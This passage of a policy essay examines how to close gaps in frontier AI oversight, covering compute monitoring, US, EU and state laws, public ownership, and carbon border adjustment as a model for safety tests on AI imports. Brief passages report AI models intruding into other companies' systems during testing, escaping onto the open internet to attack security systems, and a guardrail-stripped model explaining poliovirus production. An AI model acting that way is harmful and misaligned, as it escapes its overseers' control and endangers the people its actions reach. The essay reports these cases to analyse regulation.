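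A developer that does rent computing power can choose a private cloud with looser terms. If the public cloud holds 5% of the market, a developer it refuses can still turn to the other 95%. The developer may pay more and wait longer, but the risky training run moves to another cloud instead of stopping, a problem known as leakage. Foreign clouds add more options, and Heim and colleagues warned that AI work would migrate to places with weaker oversight unless many countries adopted similar rules.

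Developers can also divide one training run between sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. If a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally between three clouds, each provider sees only 4 × 10²⁵, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. Slower connections between distant sites make this less efficient, and the traffic between them might reveal the split. Detecting it reliably requires adding up all three providers' records, and a public cloud has no power to demand records from the other two.

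Monitoring large clusters will not catch people who run a model that someone else has trained. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter. Sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in two servers, have enough memory to hold it. Renting them at $3 per chip-hour would cost $48 an hour, and many less capable models need only one chip. A provider looking for clusters of 20,000 chips would have no reason to notice someone using one chip or sixteen.

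### Legal duties on every provider

A law can apply to private clouds as well as public ones, and to companies that use their own chips. Heim and colleagues argued that a developer should not escape oversight by calling its computing power internal, so Google would have to report the training runs it carries out in its own data centres.

The United States has been slow to write such rules. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer's work could train a large AI model with dangerous uses in hacking, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The proposal left the Secretary of Commerce to define such a model, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial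 Intelligence* notes.

In January 2025, Trump revoked the AI order, one of two executive orders behind the proposed rule. The rule was apparently still not final in spring 2026, though the source for this is *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog from VOVE ID, which sells identity checks.

Existing chip export controls contribute to the Chinese labs' shortage of computing power. They restrict who may buy advanced chips, but it is unclear whether they cover renting the same chips over the internet. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies have worked on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese lab barred from buying advanced chips may therefore be able to train on rented ones in another country.

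The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for this kind of use. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described it on 30 July as still moving through Congress. Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse in early January unless it becomes law by then. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

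Export licences can reach some developers that shareholdings and an American public cloud cannot. A data centre in the Gulf that wants Nvidia's best chips may have to accept American conditions to get them. VOVE ID says that licences for advanced chips already included customer checks by January 2026. Licences could also require a foreign cloud to refuse untested training runs. This requirement would become weaker as other countries made better chips, and it would not cover chips already delivered without such terms.

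But the proposed identification rule and the Remote Access Security Act both target foreign users. Neither would require Microsoft to report what OpenAI trains on its machines, or Amazon to report on Anthropic. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the reporting duty to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing power, a group that would include an American public owner's closest rivals. A public cloud could test the checks on its own customers first and publish their false-alarm rate and cost.

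## How much of the gap regulation closes

A law on frontier AI can bind developers directly, whoever owns them and wherever they get their chips, whereas duties on cloud providers reach developers only through their suppliers. That is the main reason to prefer regulation to buying shares. How much of the coverage gap a law closes depends on which developers meet its definitions and whether anyone enforces it. In early December 2026, California and the European Union had such laws in force, New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the US federal government had only a voluntary scheme.

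### What the rules require

| Rules | Developers covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
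| EU AI Act | Those that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal framework | Those that volunteer a closed model with strong hacking abilities | Give the government up to 30 days' access before release | None |

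SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write and publish its own framework for managing such risks. The state can fine a developer for violating its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The law would let a company drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

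The fines are small for a frontier developer. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's 3% fine would come to about $2 billion on a year of revenue at that pace.

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, if spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft.

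New York weakened its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Amendments cut the fines to a tenth of their original level (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The final version also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, and exempts academic research (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). But the state's financial regulator gets broad power to write and enforce further rules, so the law could become stricter without a new vote (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

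The EU has the strongest powers of the four. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers and to make them restrict or withdraw a model. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, but left the duties on frontier models in place. Outsiders may learn less from the EU's rules than from California's, because developers disclose information to regulators instead of publishing it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out.

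The US executive order of June 2026 lets the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in that part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the scheme voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten export controls against a company that refuses. The suspension of Fable 5 makes that threat credible. But officials can threaten one company and spare another, so the threat does not bind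 every firm as a law would.

Congress has considered several replacements. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block releases, and that their draft would also override state laws. None of these appears to have become law, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January.

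A federal law could also widen the gap for a while. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a national framework and warns that Congress could override state laws years before federal testers have working methods. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal evaluator would test each model but could not block its release, and the developer could release the model if the evaluator missed a deadline. Anthropic proposed letting the government stop or reverse a release.

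### Where developers slip through

Thresholds based on computing power lose coverage as training becomes more efficient. With the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, a model that previously needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need 8 × 10²⁵. It would be just as dangerous but would fall below the American thresholds, though it would stay well above the EU's.

A lab with little revenue can cross California's computing threshold and still avoid most of the law. It has to publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but only large developers face the civil fines. Its safety staff could still sue if it punished them for raising safety concerns.

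The revenue test could subject a publicly owned lab to stricter rules than an identical independent one. SB 53 combines the revenue of all companies under common control, so if a public fund controlled a small lab and a large power company, the lab would probably count as a large developer.

Developers can also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, perhaps to help build the next one. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but the public report is due only at release. The EU's duties likewise depend mainly on a developer putting a model on the market. A model that escaped its developer's control before release could do damage before the public had read anything about it.

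California, the EU and the federal government treat open-weight models differently. California counts publishing the weights as a release. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose what it calls systemic risk. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the federal scheme leaves them out. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would then be exempt from a review that a closed version might face.

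MacCarthy disputes the claim that a ban on dangerous open models would be unenforceable, arguing that American law can reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, where most people get or run such models. Enforcing the ban through these companies would keep a banned model away from ordinary businesses, but it would do much less against a criminal group with two servers of its own or against hosts abroad.

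In practice, these laws constrain foreign developers less than their text suggests. SB 53 doesn't exempt them, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a Beijing company with no American assets. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). The EU covers foreign developers that want to sell there, so its power over them depends on how much they value the European market.

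The EU also relies on a voluntary code of practice to spell out what the AI Act's broad duties mean. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act, but regulators then have to judge the company's own account of how it does so.

State legislation also leaves gaps for government-owned developers. In New York's bill, the definition of a "person" ends with "any other nongovernmental organization" (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). A lab run as a government agency would therefore probably not be covered, although a company with the state as a shareholder would be. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a federal owner could weaken the state's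 rules at its own developer by writing conflicting terms into a contract.

### Regulating large developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes replacing model thresholds with company thresholds. Its sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

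Training computation has arguably become a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models of this kind also improve when they get more time to think about a question, which adds nothing to the training total. The total itself is disputable, because regulators must decide whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it, and whether to count the computing power used to generate training data. Two states may decide differently, and developers can arrange their work to stay below the threshold.

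Some dangers are not tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems or spies stealing a training method. A regulator that oversees the whole company can examine its security and internal controls and ask every few months what dangerous abilities the company has found, without first deciding what counts as a new model. SB 53 partly takes this approach. One large model is enough to bring a developer under the law, but some of the developer's duties then concern how the company governs itself.

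A spending threshold would cover a well-funded lab before it had sold anything. Ineffable Intelligence, which has $1.1 billion, would qualify if it planned to spend nearly all of that in a year. A company could try to stay under the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that such attempts would be obvious among five to ten frontier firms.

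They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to it. A $1 billion threshold would miss a lab that catches up cheaply and publishes its weights. The proposal also leaves open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants undergo. If the duties were as light as SB 53's, the proposal would improve coverage without requiring much more of the covered companies.

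### What an owner can add

A controlling owner can learn things that the law does not yet require anyone to report, such as a theft of model weights that has not harmed anyone. It can also see a worrying test result the same day instead of waiting for a quarterly summary.

A public owner can also act faster than a regulator. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and developers had a year before it took effect, which is longer than open-weight models usually need to catch up with the frontier. Khan notes that American agencies must consult the public and give reasons when they change binding rules. A board can stop a training run in an afternoon, and its order also applies in the company's data centres abroad. Where the law requires only "a framework", the owner can decide what goes into it.

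A regulator with strong inspection powers could get much of an owner's access and control at every firm. Placing 20 inspectors at each of ten developers would cost $100 million a year at $500,000 per inspector, while a 5% stake in OpenAI alone was worth about $42.6 billion in the summer of 2026. Inspectors could read internal test results, and a law could let them halt a dangerous run immediately and have the company appeal afterwards. National borders would not always prevent inspection, since bank supervisors already examine the foreign branches of their own country's banks.

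A public owner keeps an advantage over a regulator in decisions that are hard to write into law, such as appointing a more cautious chief executive or moving a thousand researchers from products to safety. But it needs control of the board to make these decisions, and a government too divided to pass an inspection law may also be too divided to use its shareholder votes.

### Norway's offshore oil industry

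Norway has combined ownership and regulation in oil and gas for half a century. The state owns 67% of Equinor, which operates roughly 70% of the country's production. A separate safety authority applies the same rules to every operator, and companies need its consent before major steps such as drilling an exploration well. If the state had relied on its shares alone to make drilling safer, its standards would not have covered the other 30% of production.

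Parliament created the company, then called Statoil, in 1972, along with a directorate to oversee the whole industry. It did not want a company that competed for oil fields to supervise its rivals as well. In 2004 the government moved safety from the directorate to a new authority, leaving the directorate to manage the oil and gas. It did this to address a conflict of interest, since officials responsible for getting the most out of the fields may be reluctant to stop production. A US federal agency had a similar conflict because it both collected oil revenue and policed offshore safety, and the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

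The new Norwegian authority soon had to deal with Statoil, which was majority-owned by the state. In November 2004 gas burst from the seabed under Snorre A, a Statoil platform with more than 200 people on board. The crew stopped the leak and nobody died. The authority found 28 breaches of the rules, and Statoil later paid a fine of 80 million kroner. Although state ownership had not prevented the failures, it also did not protect the company from punishment.

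The authority's yearly surveys show that serious gas leaks fell by more than half after the early 2000s. Better technology and the companies' own efforts probably contributed, and no one can observe what would have happened without the separation of owner and regulator. But in 2019 Norway's Auditor General found that the authority's supervision had limited effect in the cases audited and that the authority was too slow to use its stronger sanctions. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011), in *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"*, compared oil administration in ten countries and concluded that separating the two roles works best where institutions are capable and political competition is strong. They studied how well countries developed their oil sectors, so their findings are weak evidence about accidents.

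The lesson about conflicts of interest applies well to AI, because a government that owns shares in a developer would lose money if a regulator delayed a release. Norway's power over the other operators applies less well, because an oil company that dislikes Norwegian rules cannot move the oil field, while an AI developer can train its next model in another country. Oil regulators can also count gas leaks, which give early warning of worse accidents, but AI has no equally good measure.

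### Testing a rule before extending it

A public owner could try a rule at its own developer while Congress prepared to apply it to all developers. The trial would be most useful where the law is vague. Khan points out that nobody has an agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, though OpenAI's plan depends on measuring both. A year's trial could show what the proposed tests cost and how often two teams of testers disagreed.

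The trial, during which the rule binds only the publicly owned firm, should be short. In the hypothetical three-firm market, covering all three firms removes about four times as much risk as covering one, so most of the benefit comes only when the law extends the rule to the other two. Those rivals have good reason to prevent the extension, because their profits are about twice as high while they are exempt.

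The owned developer's managers cannot be trusted to report on the trial either. Their firm profits most if the government abandons the rule, so they have a reason to make it look unworkable. Outside evaluators should publish the results, and Congress should set in advance a date when the rule will bind every developer unless the evaluators find that it fails.

The body that extends the rule should not answer to the fund that owns the shares, or rivals will suspect it of favoring the state's company. Current American plans would mix the two roles. The June executive order makes the Treasury one of three departments responsible for the federal testing framework, and the Sanders bill would put the commission that votes the public's shares inside the Treasury.

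## Carbon leakage and border adjustment as a model for AI

A law that binds every American developer would still leave out developers abroad, and it might send them customers and investment. Climate policy has had this problem for longer. If one region puts a price on carbon emissions, some emissions may move to places without one. The European Union has responded with a border adjustment, a charge on imports that matches the carbon price its own producers pay. An AI version could require foreign models to pass the same safety tests as domestic ones, but software is much harder to stop at a border than goods such as steel.

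### How much carbon leaks

A European steelmaker that has to pay for its emissions will charge more, so some customers will buy steel from countries without a carbon price. The company may also build its next plant in one of those countries. Leakage can happen without any trade in steel, because if Europe burns less coal, the world price of coal falls and other countries burn more. The same could happen with chips in AI. If a safety rule delays a developer's training run, its cloud provider can rent the idle chips to a rival.

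Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. The average leakage rate was 14% without a border adjustment and 6% with one. A rate of 14% means that emissions elsewhere rose by 14 tonnes for every 100 tonnes the regulated countries cut. After allowing for other differences between the scenarios, they found that a border adjustment lowered the rate by 6 percentage points. Leakage was lower when more countries took part, and higher when the target was stricter or when customers could easily replace domestic goods with foreign ones.

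Forecasts of carbon leakage without a border adjustment ranged from 2% to 41%. Branger and Quirion point out that modellers can compare their results with earlier papers and change their settings, so the forecasts may be more alike than they should be.

Studies of what actually happened had found no evidence of leakage as of 2013, according to Branger and Quirion. These studies mainly concerned the EU's emissions trading system, which makes companies hold a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit. But the EU gave heavy industry many of its allowances for free, and in 2013 an allowance cost only about €5, so companies had little reason to move. Studies that compare companies can also miss leakage through fuel prices, since cheaper coal affects every company.

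California's trading scheme did cause leakage. *Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) uses data on individual American plants and finds that companies short of money moved production and emissions to similar, underused plants in other states, while companies with easier access to money did not. It also finds that total emissions rose at the companies short of money and did not fall at the others. The leakage rate among companies short of money was therefore above 100%.

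The findings differ partly because a company can shift work to an underused plant in the next state far more easily than it can replace a European steelworks with one in India. An average across all companies can also hide leakage only at the poorer ones.

AI is probably closer to the Californian case, because a developer can move a training run to another data centre more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace. The 14% average is also a poor guide, since it covers whole economies, including home heating and local transport, which cannot move abroad. A controlling public owner could prevent the Californian response at its own developer, because its rules apply at every site the company uses, but it could not stop rivals from expanding.

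### The EU's charge on imported carbon

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the emissions released in making a product. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists the goods covered as steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. After a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions, the definitive phase began on 1 January 2026, according to S&P Global.

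Importers must buy one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other greenhouse gases. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the price follows the average at EU allowance auctions, so that importers and European producers face the same carbon cost. An importer needs fewer certificates if European producers still get free allowances for the same product, or if the foreign producer has already paid a carbon price.

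Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel in August 2026, and its production emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A European mill would have received free allowances for 1,400 tonnes of those emissions. The foreign mill paid a carbon tax of €4 a tonne at home, for a total of €8,000. The average certificate price for the year is €80. These figures are illustrative.

| Step | Certificates |
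|---|---|
| Embedded emissions | 2,000 |
| Free allowances a European mill would get | −1,400 |
| Credit for the €8,000 paid abroad | −100 |
| Certificates owed | 500 |

*SKDM'de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* (Crane, 2026) gives the actual certificate price for the third quarter as €82.32. The importer therefore owes €41,160, or about €41 per tonne of steel. Once the EU withdraws the free allowances, the same import would need 1,900 certificates, which would cost about €156 per tonne at this price. Cleaner production also reduces the charge. If the mill cut its emissions by a fifth, the importer would need 120 certificates instead of 500 under the current allowances.

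In November, the Commission set strict rules for crediting carbon prices paid abroad. The recognised systems include those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the UK, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026). An importer can deduct only what the producer paid after free allowances, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier must confirm the amount unless the importer uses a default carbon price published by the Commission.

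No importer has yet paid for a certificate. Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, reports that sales begin on 1 February 2027 and that importers have until 30 September to hand over certificates for their 2026 imports. In the first year, the EU has shown that it can calculate and publish a price, but it is too early to know whether the charge reduces leakage.

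Exports remain a problem because the EU charges for carbon in imports but does not refund its own exporters. Umweltbundesamt (2026), Germany's environment agency, warns that as free allowances disappear, European producers may lose foreign customers to competitors with weaker climate rules. The Commission has proposed a €632 million fund to help producers for two years from 2028, according to Agence Europe's *‘CBAM’ compensation*. One lobbyist quoted in EUROMETAL's *EU’s carbon border levy struggles to adjust to exports* calls the fund "a sticking-plaster on a wooden leg". Steel and aluminium associations want free allowances for exports or an equivalent rebate instead.

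A charge on steel also gives importers a reason to buy finished steel parts instead. On 1 December, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to add 417 such products from 2028, which would raise covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. Silva (2026) lists the criteria in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*: carbon must account for at least 5% of a product's cost, imports for at least 10% of the EU market, and production for at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions.

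### Safety tests as a condition of entry

A border adjustment for AI would assess test results instead of tonnes of carbon, and require permission to sell instead of certificates. A charge makes sense for carbon because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, and a cut elsewhere can make up for it. A condition of sale suits AI better than a charge, because a developer should not be able to pay for the right to sell a model that helps people build biological weapons.

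Just Security proposed such a condition in 2026. The United States would test all capable models, American and Chinese, for their potential to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons and to escape human control. Developers could sell the models that passed, and officials could withdraw a model if later tests revealed a flaw. The proposal was a response to officials who, after the release of Kimi K3, had suggested restricting Chinese models in particular, for example through emergency economic powers. In a letter, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

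China could hardly object in principle, because its own screening before release applies to both foreign and domestic developers. If American testers followed the EU's approach to credits, they would give none for political screening, but they could accept a Chinese lab's tests for biological risks if an independent evaluator had certified the results.

Most parts of the EU system have a possible counterpart:

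| EU carbon charge | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Goods from listed industries | Models above a set level of capability |
| Embedded emissions | Test results and accidents during development |
| Certificates | Permission to sell |
| Default figures when a producer has no data | Refusal of models nobody has tested |
| Credit for carbon prices paid abroad | Acceptance of equivalent foreign tests |
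| Extension to products made of steel | Extension to apps built on untested models |

An export rebate has no sensible counterpart for AI. American developers that had to pass tests would still compete abroad with developers that didn't. But exempting exported models would be a bad remedy, because someone abroad could use an exported model to attack American computers.

The hypothetical three-firm market illustrates what a condition on imports might achieve. When only the publicly owned firm meets the standard, total risk is 7.75. Suppose one of its two rivals is foreign. Total risk falls to 6 whether that rival accepts the standard to keep selling or leaves the market, but if it leaves, customers pay 4.67 per unit instead of 4. The firm that left may then sell more in other countries. If it sells an extra 1.75 units there, half of what it gave up, the world is no safer than before.

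In this example the other domestic rival remains exempt, which would be hard to defend. If the United States demanded OpenAI's standard from Moonshot but not from Google or Meta, it would ask more of a foreign firm than of most American ones. That would be a trade barrier rather than an adjustment. A border condition should therefore follow a domestic law that binds every developer, and a public owner cannot create such a law through its shares.

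### Why software is harder than steel

A government applying a border adjustment to AI would, like an investor coalition, have no unit of danger comparable to a tonne of carbon. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Testers can still measure particular abilities, such as how often a model writes a working cyberattack. But each government would have to choose a passing mark, and would be tempted to choose one its own companies meet.

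Imported steel has to cross a physical border, while anyone with an internet connection can download open weights. If importers avoid the EU's carbon charge on 2% of their steel, the charge still applies to the other 98%, but a single copy of a dangerous model can be duplicated for everyone who wants it.

Testers would also have to examine open models as criminals would use them. MacCarthy gives the example of a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus in a laboratory in order to start a pandemic. Someone had already removed the model's guardrails, and it answered. The original version might have refused in a test.

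Some models can do harm before anyone sells them. The intrusion at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing a model, and Just Security reports that Anthropic's models also got onto the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. Neither company noticed until days or weeks later. A foreign lab with no American customers could have the same accident.

The EU's method suggests a partial remedy because it bases its charge on how steel was made. The US could likewise require developers, as a condition of entry to its market, to provide evidence that they contained their models during training and testing. This would give labs that want American customers a reason to be careful, but it would not affect a military lab or a company that sells only in its own country.

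Other countries may object even to a fair rule. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised CBAM as a unilateral measure, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track?* (2026) says that critics abroad increasingly depict it as a way to protect European industry and raise money. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid treating foreign goods worse than similar domestic ones, with exceptions for health and national security. How these rules apply to AI is uncertain, partly because lawyers could dispute whether a downloaded model is a good or a service. A government that set the same tests for all models would have a much better defence than one that restricted only Chinese models.

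### Paying others not to expand

Another way to prevent leakage is to pay the producers who would cause it. In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad considers a group of countries that wants to limit emissions while the rest of the world does not. If the group mines less coal, the price rises, and other countries open mines that were not worth opening before. Harstad proposes that the group buy the rights to those deposits and leave the coal in the ground.

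Suppose coal from one deposit costs $75 a tonne to mine, and the price is about to rise to $80. The owner would earn only $5 a tonne, so it should accept an offer of $6 a tonne for the deposit, even if burning each tonne would do $40 of damage. Once the group owns all such deposits, a small price rise no longer leads to more mining elsewhere. In Harstad's model the result is efficient even though the other countries adopt no climate policy.

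In AI, this would mean paying uncovered developers not to expand in response to a safety standard, which could be far cheaper than buying them. In the three-firm market, each rival expands from 3 units to 3.5 when the standard binds only the owned firm. If both rivals stayed at 3, each would earn 12 instead of 12.25, so a payment of slightly more than 0.25 to each would be enough. Total risk would fall from 7.75 to 7, and the leakage rate would be zero. But customers would pay 4 per unit instead of 3.5, and antitrust law may prohibit a publicly owned firm or its owner from paying competitors to sell less. Congress would probably have to authorise the scheme.

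In practice, a fund might pay a struggling lab to postpone a training run that it could barely afford. But the lab's founders could take the money and start another lab, whereas a coal deposit stays where it is. Other people might found labs in the hope of a payment, and existing labs would have reason to exaggerate their plans. A payment would also come too late once a lab had published its weights. Chips are more like coal deposits because a fund could rent them and leave them idle, but manufacturers can make more if the price rises.

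Governments may not want to pay either. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave a large oil field under the Yasuní rainforest untouched if other countries contributed about $3.6 billion. By 2013 it had received roughly $13 million, and it abandoned the plan. Each country could benefit without contributing, and the same would be true for the rest of the world if an American fund paid foreign labs to slow down.

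### Agreements among states

Two governments with equivalent rules don't need a border charge between them. In November 2026 the UK and the EU finished negotiating a link between their carbon markets, which could exempt about £6.5 billion of British exports from CBAM, according to Business Quarter's *UK–EU carbon agreement targets industrial export costs* (2026). They hope to start the link in January 2028. The two sides already had similar trading systems that measured emissions in the same units, whereas governments negotiating over AI would first have to agree on what to measure.

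Britain wants to begin that work through the G20, a forum of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Governments should direct AI towards public benefit and keep it from people who would misuse it. The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

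The independent checks would do the most to narrow the coverage gap, because without them nobody could tell whether two countries were applying the same standard. The announcement proposes no limit on the speed of development and no penalty for a country that breaks its commitments. Britain also plans to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids burdening only British developers, but it leaves them without such a law if the talks take a long time.

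Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries, so an agreement without either would leave a large gap. The carbon models also support this, since leakage falls as more countries join.

A condition on market access could help secure China's cooperation. MacCarthy argues that the United States would have more leverage in safety talks with Beijing if every model had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market, and that exempting open-weight models gives up this leverage. But the same pressure could backfire. Branger and Quirion note that carbon border charges might encourage other countries to join a climate coalition or might start a trade war.

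Chinese developers may also distrust tests run by an American agency. Just Security suggests that a neutral international body could test models from both countries, with governments accepting its results. A public owner that controls a developer could help start such a body by opening that developer to foreign inspectors. The two governments could then learn which secrets an inspection exposes before requiring inspections of every company.
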